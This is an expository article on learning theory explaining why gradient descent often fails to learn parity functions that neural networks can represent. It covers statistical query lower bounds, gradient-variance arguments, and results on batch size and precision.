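# Representability versus learnability in neural networks: why gradient descent often fails to find solutions that exist

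## Representing a function and learning it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match known answers. A function is *representable* if some setting of the weights, in a network of reasonable size, computes it. It is *learnable by gradient descent* if the usual kind of training, starting from weights chosen at random in a specified way, reaches low error on new inputs in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the input size. Under polynomial growth, doubling the input size multiplies the number of steps by a roughly fixed factor, while under exponential growth it squares the number. Whatever a network can learn, it can also represent, at least approximately. But it can't always learn what it can represent, even when the function is simple enough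 for anyone to compute with pencil and paper. The standard example is parity, the function that determines whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

### Parity and modular addition

For a subset S containing k of the d input bits, the parity function depends only on whether the number of 1s in S is odd or even. It is called full parity when S contains every bit and sparse parity when k is small compared with d. In the sparse case, the learner also has to discover which bits are in S.

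Parity is commonly written in two ways. With bits written as 0 and 1, it is the remainder when the sum of the bits in S is divided by 2, so an odd sum gives 1 and an even sum gives 0. If 0 is replaced by +1 and 1 by −1, parity is the product of the entries in S, because each −1 flips the sign. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and S = {1, 3}, the sum is 2, which gives 0, and the product is (−1)(−1) = +1, which also means even. The sum is easier to use for counting and algebra, while the product is easier to use for taking averages.

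Modular addition takes N whole numbers, each from 0 to q − 1, and returns the remainder of their sum after division by the modulus q. Clock arithmetic is the case q = 12, where 9 + 7 gives 4. Full parity is the case q = 2 with N = d.

Parity is poorly suited to any method that relies on similarity between inputs. Flipping any bit in S changes the label, so under full parity, where S contains all d bits, an input's d nearest neighbours all have the opposite label.

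### Networks, losses and gradients

The networks in most of the theory have one hidden layer of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units,

f(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where n, the number of hidden units, is the width.

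A loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Squared loss, for instance, is the average squared difference between output and correct answer. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is one complete setting of the weights. The gradient lists the slope of this landscape in the direction of every weight, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

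new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step.

The *population gradient* is the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. For 30 uniformly random bits, computing it means averaging over more than a billion inputs, so practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. These estimates are correct on average, but each one is noisy.

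A kernel method maps each input to a list of features, fixed without using the labels, and learns only a linear combination of them. The kernel is a formula for the similarity between two inputs' feature lists, and using it often avoids computing the lists themselves. With squared loss, the training problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum, and success depends on whether the fixed features suit the task. A neural network also learns its features, which makes it far more flexible but makes the training problem non-convex.

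### Three questions about one network

A trained network may give wrong answers for any of three reasons. There may be no good setting of the weights (a problem of expressivity). A good setting may exist, but training did not reach it (optimisation). Or training may have reached a setting that fits the training examples but fails on new inputs (generalisation).

These questions are easy to confuse. A wide enough network can fit every training example of a parity function by acting as a lookup table, yet do no better than chance on other inputs, so low training error is little evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Experimenters can rule out this problem by training on every possible input. If a sufficiently expressive network still fails, the failure is one of training.

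A claim that a single fixed function is hard to learn must specify the training method and the type of network. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, a degenerate "algorithm" can learn one particular function perfectly by ignoring its data and always returning that function.

### Building parity out of ReLU units

Parity passes the first test easily. The trick is that the answer depends only on a count. Let s be the number of 1s among three bits, and consider

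s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2).

| s | first term | second term | third term | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The total is a zigzag that rises with slope 1, bends downward at s = 1 because of the second term, and bends up again at s = 2 because of the third. Since s is never negative, the first term equals ReLU(s), so three hidden units are enough. Each additional bit requires one more bend. To compute the parity of a subset S, the network gives every hidden unit input weight 1 on the bits in S and 0 on the rest.

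Shoshani and Shamir state the general result for inputs of +1 and −1. For any set S of k input bits, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width k + 1 computes the parity of the bits in S exactly on every input, and the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares, biases included) is at most 6k^(3/2). For 30 bits, that means 31 units and a norm below 1,000. The bound on the norm matters because training could not reasonably be expected to find a solution with extremely large weights. Their main theorem is that a noisy form of gradient descent fails on any fixed parity of sufficient size. They prove the representation result first to rule out the explanation that the network is too weak to compute the parity.

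The construction is robust, and it is not the only one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) give another in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. It uses about 3d/2 units in groups of three, and each group outputs a small bump at one even value of the count and zero at the other values. The sum of the bumps is nonzero for even counts and zero for odd ones.

### Recovering the subset by algebra

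Parity is also learnable if the learner need not be a neural network. Let the bits be 0 or 1, and let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns v₁, …, v_d, using arithmetic with only the values 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together to cancel unknowns.

Suppose there are three bits, S is unknown, and the examples are these:

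- input 1, 1, 0 with label 1, so v₁ + v₂ = 1
- input 0, 1, 1 with label 1, so v₂ + v₃ = 1
- input 1, 1, 1 with label 0, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the last cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. So S = {1, 3}, and the learner can label all eight inputs correctly, including the five outside its training set.

With d bits, Gaussian elimination needs d linearly independent examples, and slightly more than d random draws are enough to supply them. It takes on the order of d³ elementary steps. For 30 bits, that is roughly 30 examples and 27,000 steps, compared with more than a billion candidate subsets. Parity can therefore be learned from few examples with little computation, provided the labels are correct. Elimination treats each example as an exact equation, so one wrong label can make it return the wrong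 subset.

### Why a nearly right parity earns no credit

Gradient descent improves its current guess, so it matters whether a partly correct guess scores better than a wrong one. Correlation is the natural measure of how well a guess matches the target. The correlation between a function f and the parity of a subset S of the input bits is the average, over all inputs x, of f(x) times that parity, with bits and parities written as +1 or −1. This average is also called the Fourier coefficient of f at S. If f also takes only the values +1 and −1, a correlation of 1 means the two functions always agree, −1 means they always disagree, and 0 means they agree on exactly half the inputs.

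The product of the parities of {1, 2} and {2, 3} is x₁x₂·x₂x₃, which reduces to x₁x₃ because x₂ times itself is always 1. Under uniform inputs, the four combinations of x₁ and x₃ are equally likely, and two give +1 and two give −1, so the product averages 0. The same holds for any two different subsets. Bits that belong to both cancel, at least one bit is left over, and a product of independent bits that each average 0 also averages 0. Two functions whose product averages 0 are called *orthogonal*.

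Suppose the target is the parity of 30 bits and a learner has found 29 of them. If it predicts the parity of those 29, it agrees with the target exactly half the time, which is no better than random guessing. A guess that shares no bits with the target would be equally accurate.

There are 2^d parities on d bits. They are mutually orthogonal, and every function of those bits is a weighted sum of them, with the Fourier coefficients as weights. When the function takes only the values +1 and −1, the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. Such a function can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more in absolute value with at most 100 parities, however large d is.

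All this assumes uniform inputs. If each bit is +1 with probability three quarters, and so averages 0.5, then two parities that differ in a single bit have correlation 0.5, and the nearly right guess does predict the target better than chance.

### Perceptrons and the XOR problem

Early doubts about parity concerned whether a learning machine could represent it, while learning was considered settled. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, combined evidence from many simple detectors. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines it as a fixed set of yes/no tests on the input, called partial predicates, with freely adjustable weights and a threshold on the weighted sum. This structure is close to a kernel method, since it applies a linear rule to fixed features. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had already noted that the perceptron's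 training rule is guaranteed to find suitable weights if they exist, but it was still an open question when they exist.

A single threshold on the raw bits cannot compute the parity of two bits, also called exclusive-or (XOR). The 1967 proof treats the opposite task, answering yes when the two bits are equal. With weights a and b and threshold θ, the weighted sum must exceed θ for the input 0, 0, so 0 > θ. It must not exceed θ for 1, 0 or 0, 1, so a ≤ θ and b ≤ θ. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 2θ, which is below θ because θ is negative. But the input 1, 1 requires a + b > θ, a contradiction.

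The general theorem is that a perceptron can compute the parity of d input points only if at least one of its partial predicates looks at all d. Parity does not change when the points are rearranged, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial in the number of 1s, and its degree is at most the largest number of points that any one predicate examines. To compute parity, this polynomial must cross the threshold between each count and the next, d times in all, so its degree must be at least d. A perceptron whose detectors each see only a small patch of the input therefore cannot compute parity. The result applies to fixed local detectors and does not rule out networks with a trainable hidden layer.

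Once networks had hidden units, the main difficulty was training them rather than representing the function. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985, published as a book chapter in 1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams draw an XOR network with one hidden unit. The unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then a weight of −2 cancels the inputs' direct contributions to the output. They credit Minsky and Papert with recognizing that enough hidden units can support any mapping, but that no learning rule of comparable power was known for them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams proposed backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient through hidden layers.

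Gradient descent worked on small cases. Rumelhart and colleagues reported an XOR run that reached a solution after 558 passes through the four input patterns, and only two of their hundreds of XOR runs got stuck. They also tried parity on two to eight bits. A four-bit network with four hidden units took 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns. Its hidden units learned to count the zeros in the input, much as a person designing the network would have them count ones. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that local minima, where training can get stuck short of a solution, were irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks. The parity evidence for this was thin, because eight bits is a small problem and the four-bit run used every possible pattern, so it could not show how the network would handle new inputs.

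### Small networks that fall short of their capacity

Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) prove in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with as many hidden units as input bits, plus a bias at the output, can compute full parity. To compare what such networks can represent with what they learn, they trained networks with 10 or 16 hidden units on full parity of 1 to 17 bits, with three runs for each length. The training set always contained all 2^d inputs of d bits, so the results did not depend on generalisation.

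The 10-unit network should be able to handle every length up to 10 bits, and the 16-unit network every length up to 16, but neither did. Peri and colleagues report that a network with exactly as many hidden units as bits seems unable to learn the task, even though it has the capacity to represent it, and that extra units help the optimiser find better weights.

The significance of these failures depends on how the networks were trained. The experiments used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, with a single learning rate and at most 5,000 passes through the data. For inputs of up to 15 bits, one batch held the entire data set, so every step followed the exact population gradient and sampling noise cannot explain the failures at those sizes. But each pass was then only one step, so a run had at most 5,000 steps, and fewer if the loss stopped improving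 for a while. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because training was short, and a network of the minimum width is probably the hardest kind to train.

However, extra width does not always make training succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their networks ten hidden units per input bit, several times as many as their own construction requires, and trained them on the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of input bits, d, grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than random guessing in any reasonable time, although Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a few dozen examples.

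## Why the gradient barely depends on which parity is the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on parities of around 30 bits, and the networks did no better than guessing, although they had more than enough units to compute the answer. The researchers' explanation is that gradient descent gets information about the target only through the gradient, and the population gradient is nearly the same for every parity. A network that follows it therefore ends up with nearly the same weights whichever parity is the target.

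### How far the target can move the gradient

Let H be a set of |H| possible targets, and let h be the true target, drawn uniformly at random from H. Fix the network's weights without looking at h. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x at those weights, and gⱼ(x) for the rate at which this output changes as weight j changes. Let G² be the average over inputs of g₁(x)² + g₂(x)² + …, with one term for each weight, so that G measures how strongly the output responds to the weights overall. Neither f nor G depends on h.

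Each possible target has its own population gradient at this setting. The variance of the gradient across targets is the average squared distance between the gradient for a random h and the mean of the gradients for all of H. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every two targets in H are orthogonal, and the average of h(x)² is at most 1 for each of them, then

variance across targets ≤ G²/|H|.

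The proof for squared loss takes a few lines. With the loss ½(f(x) − h(x))², the slope in the direction of weight j is

E[(f(x) − h(x))·gⱼ(x)] = E[f(x)·gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)·gⱼ(x)],

where E means the average over inputs. The first term on the right does not contain h. Everything the slope reveals about the target is in the second term, which is the correlation between h and the function gⱼ.

One function cannot correlate strongly with many orthogonal targets. The targets behave like perpendicular directions, and the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. So the squared correlations of gⱼ with all the members of H sum to at most E[gⱼ(x)²], and their average over H is at most E[gⱼ(x)²]/|H|. Summing over all the weights shows that the average squared distance of the gradient from the fixed vector with entries E[f(x)·gⱼ(x)] is at most G²/|H|.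 The average squared distance from the mean gradient is no larger, because the mean minimizes average squared distance.

With three bits there are eight parities. Suppose gⱼ(x) equals x₁x₂ for some weight j. If the target is the parity of {1, 2}, it shifts the slope for that weight by 1, and the other seven targets don't shift it. The average squared shift is 1/8. If gⱼ has the same mean square but correlates equally with all eight parities, each target shifts the slope by 1/√8, and the average squared shift is again 1/8. A few targets can shift the slope a lot, or many can shift it slightly, but the squared shifts add up to the same total.

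The theorem also covers losses that depend only on the label times the output, if their slope is at most 1 in absolute value. An example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h(x)f(x)), which is zero once the output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The proof barely changes, because a label can only be +1 or −1, so any expression involving it splits into a part without the label and a part that is the label times something else. Only the second part depends on the target, and it is again a correlation.

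### The size of the signal at 30 bits

There are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, parities on 30 bits. The square root of that number is 32,768, so for a randomly chosen target, the gradient typically differs from its mean over all targets by at most G/32,768, or about 0.00003G.

When SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples, the error is of order G/√b. For a batch of 1,000, that is about 0.03G, a thousand times the shift that the target causes. The batch would need about as many examples as there are possible inputs to reduce the error to the size of the shift.

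| Bits (d) | Number of parities | Typical shift, at most | Noise of a 1,000-example batch, relative to that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03G | 1 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.001G | 32 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.00003G | 1,000 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.000001G | 33,000 |

These figures compare the overall lengths of two vectors, so they indicate how hard the problem is but do not yet prove that gradient descent fails.

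The experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fits them well. They put each input bit in S with probability one half, so S usually contained about half the bits. They trained their one-hidden-layer networks on the hinge loss and plotted accuracy against training iterations for several values of d. Accuracy rose more slowly as d grew, and at around d = 30 it stayed flat. Other obstacles that grow with d could produce similar curves, so the theorem is the main support for this explanation.

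### From a weak signal to a failed run

The variance bound applies to one setting of the weights, chosen independently of the target. Training passes through thousands of settings, and each depends on the gradients before it, so small amounts of information about the target could accumulate.

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) addresses this problem for periodic functions of a weighted sum, whose gradients are similarly uninformative, and its argument carries over to parities. Suppose that at each step the learner submits its current weights and receives some vector within ε of the true gradient. If the mean gradient over all targets is also within ε of the true gradient, the learner may receive that mean, which contains no information about the target.

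By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random target's gradient is more than ε from the mean is at most the variance divided by ε². If the first gradient is within ε of the mean, the learner's next weights are the same as for almost any other target, and the same bound applies again. Over T steps, the probability that any answer depended on the target is at most T times the variance divided by ε².

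For 30 bits and ε = 0.01G, roughly the accuracy of a batch of 10,000 examples, the chance is about one in 100,000 per step. The total chance over 10,000 steps is still below 10%. So with probability above 90%, the trained network is one the learner would have produced without any information about the target, and such a network agrees with a random parity about half the time. At 60 bits, the same guarantee holds for about ten trillion steps.

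Rescaling a tiny gradient so that steps have a normal length does not get around this, because it multiplies the errors in the gradient by the same factor. Shamir notes that rescaling would help only if the gradients were extremely precise to begin with.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams asked whether training would get stuck in local minima, but a loss with no bad local minima can still be so flat that the gradient gives almost no indication of which way to move. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can represent every parity, and the paper proves that from any setting short of the optimum, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. But for parity, the path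 may have to start at a saddle point, where the slope is zero although the point is not a minimum. Near an ordinary saddle, the loss falls roughly with the square of the distance moved. Near the saddles the paper finds for d-bit parity, it falls roughly with the distance to the power d/2 or higher. At 30 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary networks may have worse landscapes than this, but the example shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima.

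### Learning from approximate averages

The connection between parity and uninformative averages predates deep learning. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns looked for learning algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong. One wrong label can break an algorithm that draws conclusions from single examples, such as Gaussian elimination, so Kearns defined a learner that never sees individual examples.

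A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a yes/no question about a labelled example, such as "does the label equal x₁x₄?", along with a tolerance τ. It receives an estimate of how often the answer is yes over the whole distribution, which may be any number within τ of the true frequency. Later versions of the SQ model also allow queries for the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. A learner is efficient if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow at most polynomially with the input size and each query is quick to evaluate on an example.

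Answering a query to within a tolerance τ from real data takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, or roughly 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. An SQ algorithm can therefore run on ordinary data, and Kearns proved that it can also run on data with random label errors, even at error rates approaching one half. Nearly every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable turned out to be learnable by an efficient SQ algorithm. Parity was the notable exception, and Kearns proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn it.

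The query about x₁x₄ tests only whether S = {1, 4}, because the label always equals x₁x₄ for that S and equals it exactly half the time for every other S. More complicated queries would not help much. Reyzin (2020) explains in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that every query splits into a part that does not involve the target and a correlation between the target and a function the learner has chosen. The proof for the hinge loss uses the same split. A learner that knows the input distribution can compute the first part itself, so only the correlation gives it information about the target.

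A function with values between −1 and 1 has a correlation of more than τ in absolute value with at most 1/τ² parities. If the target is any other parity, 0 is a permitted reply. With τ = 0.01, a reply of 0 rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so a learner may need more than 100,000 queries to find the target among the 2^30 parities on 30 bits, and more than 100 trillion on 60 bits.

The SQ dimension extends this count to classes whose members are only nearly orthogonal. It is the largest number s such that the class contains s functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/s in absolute value. Reyzin gives the standard lower bound, due to Blum and colleagues in 1994, that a learner needs at least (sτ² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance τ. All 2^d parities are mutually orthogonal, so their SQ dimension is 2^d, the largest possible for a class of that size.

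The bound rules out weak approximation of parities by efficient SQ algorithms, as well as perfect learning. *Weak approximation* means doing better than chance by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially in the input size. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) states that a deterministic SQ algorithm with tolerance s^(−1/3) needs at least s^(1/3)/2 − 1 queries to produce a function whose correlation with the target is s^(−1/3). For 30-bit parities, that is 511 queries for an accuracy of 50.05%. For 300-bit parities, it is about 6 × 10²⁹ queries for an accuracy too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

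Other classes have the same problem if they contain enough parities. A decision tree with about d nodes can compute the parity of any log₂ d of its d input bits. The number of ways to choose those bits grows faster than any polynomial in d, so Reyzin concludes that decision trees cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries either.

### Gradient descent as a series of queries

Each entry of the population gradient is an average over labelled examples. With squared loss, the entry for weight j is the average of (f(x) − y)·gⱼ(x), where y is the label. Once the averaged quantity is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, this is a statistical query (SQ). A step of gradient descent is then one query per weight, and a run with polynomially many weights and steps makes polynomially many queries. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes the general point that gradient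 methods that receive approximate gradients are SQ algorithms, because a gradient is an expectation. Ordinary networks of modest size can represent every parity, so Furman and colleagues conclude that these networks can represent targets that gradient descent, modelled in this way, cannot learn in polynomially many steps.

For experiments of moderate size, the variance bound is more informative than a count of queries. The 30-bit network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had 300 hidden units and about 9,600 weights and biases. If each of these requires one query per step, training uses up the 100,000 queries in about eleven steps, after which the count guarantees nothing. The variance argument treats the whole gradient as a single answer, so adding weights does not reduce the number of steps it covers. The SQ result has the advantage of also covering learners that use averages other than gradients.

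Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, counts most convex optimisation techniques among the methods that SQ algorithms capture. Reyzin adds support vector machines, simulated annealing, k-means clustering and many others, and lists only a few techniques with no known SQ version: variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. Parity is therefore hard for most methods of learning from data, not just for neural networks, because these methods rely on averages, and averages reveal almost nothing about a parity function.

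### Why a larger network does not help

The proof holds for any network depth, width and activation function, which affect the bound only through G. Each weight adds a term to G², so G² grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights as long as the individual terms stay moderate. Each additional input bit, however, doubles |H|. If the number of weights grows polynomially with d, the ratio G²/|H| therefore still shrinks exponentially.

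Each new weight adds one function gⱼ. If the average square of gⱼ is 1, gⱼ can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 parities. The network would therefore need more than 5 × 10¹⁵ weights for half of all 60-bit parities to have such a correlation with at least one weight's function.

The argument does not rule out learning with an exponentially large network. Such a network could have a hidden layer with one fixed unit for each of the 2^d parities, with training adjusting only the output weights. Then gⱼ is the j-th parity, G² equals 2^d, and the theorem's bound is 1, so it imposes no restriction. If the outputs start at zero, the population gradient has one nonzero entry, at the correct unit. Even for 30 bits, a batch of 1,000 examples would make that entry stand out from the noise in the other billion. But building such a layer amounts to listing every possible answer in advance.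 Under the variance theorem, gradient descent therefore needs either an impractically large network or an impractically precise gradient.

Extra width can still help with other difficulties, such as the failures of minimum-width networks that Peri and colleagues observed. The argument in this section does not account for those failures, because the runs used the exact population gradient on inputs of up to 15 bits, and the target was always full parity rather than a random choice. At 15 bits, the theorem allows a typical shift of up to 0.006G, which is easily visible in exact calculations.

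### Relaxing the assumptions

The bound is an average over a random choice of target, so it does not apply to any particular parity. If the designer knows the subset S, the network can start from weights that already compute the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the random choice of S. Showing that a single fixed parity is hard to learn requires a further argument about the starting weights.

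The collection of targets must also be large. If S must contain exactly three of the 30 bits, only 4,060 parities remain. The theorem then allows a typical shift of 0.016G, comparable to the noise in a batch of about 4,000 examples. The bound is no longer a serious obstacle in this case, although this does not guarantee that training will succeed.

A class of functions can have a large SQ dimension even if most of its members are easy to learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) describes a class that contains all the parities and a far larger number of functions that almost always equal the first input bit. The parities make its SQ dimension at least 2^d, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn every member. But a function drawn at random from the class is almost certainly one of the easy ones, so a learner that always answers with the first bit will nearly always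 be right.

Abbe and Sandon measure the difficulty of a typical target by its cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation between two independently drawn targets. Two uniformly random parities have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 2^(−d). In the mixed class it is close to 1.

The parities are orthogonal because the inputs are uniform. If the bits lean towards +1, different parities correlate with one another, and the proof no longer works as written. If the correlations between targets are at most c in absolute value, the bound rises from G²/|H| to G²(1/|H| + c), by a lemma of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In the earlier example, where each bit was +1 with probability three quarters, c is at least 0.5, so the bound is too weak to be of much use. Non-uniform inputs can make parity learnable, though how much they help depends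 on the bias and on the size of S.

The assumption about precision needs the most care, because a learner that could compute the population gradient exactly might identify the target from even the smallest dependence on it. With 30 input bits, ordinary computer arithmetic can easily represent a shift of 0.00003G, and in practice sampling noise hides the signal. The proofs so far allow the errors to be chosen to hide the target as well as possible, but sampling noise isn't chosen that way. A batch gradient is computed from actual examples with correct labels, which makes it more informative than an imprecise value of the average gradient.

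With a batch of one, the gradient can reveal the whole example. The slope for the weight between input bit i and a hidden unit is xᵢ times a factor that is the same for every i. Unless that factor is zero, the slopes give the input, up to an overall sign. A learner that recorded them, along with the labels, could find the parity by Gaussian elimination. For this reason, Abbe and Sandon argue that a small variance across targets does not by itself prove that SGD fails. They maintain that SGD with exact arithmetic can learn parities if someone chooses the network and its starting weights carefully enough, without knowing which parity is the target.

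This also limits what we can conclude from the SQ model about everyday training. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) argues that gradient methods fit the model because each step averages over a batch of random examples. That is a fair description of large batches, but Reyzin points out that SGD is not strictly a statistical algorithm, although a noisy variant is.

Reyzin also describes a version of the model in which each reply is the actual average over a fresh random sample, so the errors are random rather than chosen to mislead the learner. The learner still needs a total number of examples on the order of the SQ dimension, which is 2^d for parities. SGD differs from this model because it computes thousands of gradient entries from the same batch, while each sample here answers only one yes/no query.

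Abbe and Sandon close part of the gap by replacing the worst-case errors with random ones. They add a little Gaussian noise to the weights at every step of gradient descent on the population loss. For a random parity and a network of polynomial size, they prove that this method stays exponentially close to chance for exponentially many steps. The noise may be exponentially small. Abbe and Sandon note that Gaussian elimination would still work with noise this small in the labels, so the result does not depend on any meaningful corruption of the data.

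The population gradient is an average over all possible inputs, but practitioners often reuse a fixed training set. If that set is large enough, its average gradient is close to the population gradient and the same difficulty returns, but a network can memorise a smaller set. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black with probability one half and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Abbe and Sandon expect the same outcome for the parity of only half the squares. It should not matter which half, because the starting weights are random and treat all squares alike. Gaussian elimination on the 169 bits would have needed fewer than 200 of those images to identify the target.

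## How precision, batch size and network design change what can be learned

The failure results so far apply to gradients averaged over many examples and do not cover SGD that takes one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), proved that this kind of SGD can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples. For each such algorithm, they construct a polynomial-size network with particular starting weights that matches the algorithm's accuracy almost exactly when trained with SGD. The starting weights depend on neither the target nor the data, so they do not contain the answer. Gaussian elimination is one of these algorithms, so SGD can learn parities, and the statement that gradient descent cannot learn parity is false if taken literally.

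### Running an algorithm through gradient updates

A learning algorithm that receives examples one at a time updates its memory by combining it with each new example. If the algorithm is efficient, a circuit of polynomially many logic gates can compute this update, and a network can simulate the circuit. But gradient descent normally changes every weight at every step, which would soon break the circuit. The network must also store the algorithm's memory in those same weights.

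To protect the circuit, Abbe and Sandon use an activation function that is constant over some intervals. They set the weights so that the inputs to the circuit's units always fall within those intervals. A small change to a weight leading into such a unit doesn't affect the unit's output, so the gradient for that weight is exactly zero and gradient descent doesn't change it.

The memory consists of the weights on connections from a unit that always outputs 1. Separate control units determine whether a memory weight can change. When they block a change, every path from that weight to the network's output passes through a unit whose activation function is flat at its current input, so the gradient for that weight is zero. When they allow one, the gradient has a known size, and Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate and starting values so that the update flips the stored bit.

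A simplified version with three input bits shows how an update can store an example. The squared loss is ½(f − y)², the network's output f stays at +1 throughout training, and the first example has the input 1, 0, 1 and the label y = −1. The slope of the loss for a memory weight is (f − y)·g = 2g, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The control units open the i-th weight only when the i-th input bit is 1, and g is −1 for open weights and 0 for closed ones. With a learning rate of ½, the update adds 1 to each open weight, so three memory weights that started at 0, 0, 0 become 1, 0, 1, a copy of the input. On the next example, these weights feed into the circuit like any other signal, so it can use the stored equation in the next step of elimination.

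An example labelled +1 would have left the weights unchanged, because f − y would be zero. This is harmless for parity, since examples that share a label are enough to determine S. In other problems, skipping examples would distort the training data, so Abbe and Sandon attach random bits to the inputs to correct for this.

The construction works with finite precision, tolerating an error of up to 1/(d²t) in every weight at every step, where d is the number of bits and t is the number of examples. For 100 bits and 1,000 examples, that is 10⁻⁷. With this tolerance, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm would need more than 10¹⁵ queries to learn 100-bit parities. The bound does not apply to one-example SGD because its gradients are not population averages.

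Abbe and Sandon concede there may be no practical reason to train a network this way. The theorem matters because it rules out any proof of failure that covers all networks, starting weights and versions of SGD.

### Batch size against precision

Larger batches eventually remove this ability. For gradient descent with fresh batches of b examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, Abbe and Sandon prove that

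probability of error ≥ ½ − (J/σ)·(1/b + c)^(1/4).

Here c is the cross-predictability, which is 2^(−d) for random parities, and J is the typical gradient length summed over a run with random labels. If J is ten times σ and d is large, the bound guarantees accuracy below 51% only when b reaches about 10¹², and it guarantees nothing when b = 1.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, locate the change more exactly. (PAC learning is learning from random labelled examples.) In their model, the computer clips each entry of each example's gradient to the range from −1 to 1, averages over the batch, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ. They prove two thresholds for a run of T steps on a network with p weights:

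- If b < 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that works from random examples.
- If b > C·log(Tp/δ)/ρ², where C is a constant, SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm, up to a difference of δ in the error.

When T and p are polynomial in d, the second condition holds if b grows faster than log(d)/ρ². What happens between the thresholds is not known.

The first threshold depends on whether a learner can recover an exact count from a batch average. If the learner asks a yes/no question about each of b examples, the average answer is the number of yeses divided by b. If the error in that average is smaller than 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/b recovers the exact count. Encoding the questions as gradients requires the error to be four times smaller, below 1/(8b).

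A learner can extract a complete example using exact counts. It builds up a string of leading bits and, in each fresh batch, counts the examples that begin with that string and how many of those have a 1 in each later position. If only one example matches, the later counts are its remaining bits. If several match, the learner extends the string by a 0 or a 1, with probabilities proportional to the counts, and repeats with a new batch. With uniform bits and batches of 8,000, about 13 bits single out one example. The method needs many counts from the same batch, which SGD can provide but the fresh-sample version of the SQ model cannot.

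The second threshold comes from comparing rounding error with sampling error. A batch average typically differs from the population average by about 1/√b. Once b is well above 1/ρ², that difference is smaller than the rounding error, so the population average would be an equally valid result. The threshold includes a logarithm because this must hold for every weight at every step.

| Precision ρ | Any sample-based learner possible for batches below | 1/ρ² |
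|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ | 32 | 65,536 |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 8,192 | 4.3 billion |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2.1 million | 280 trillion |

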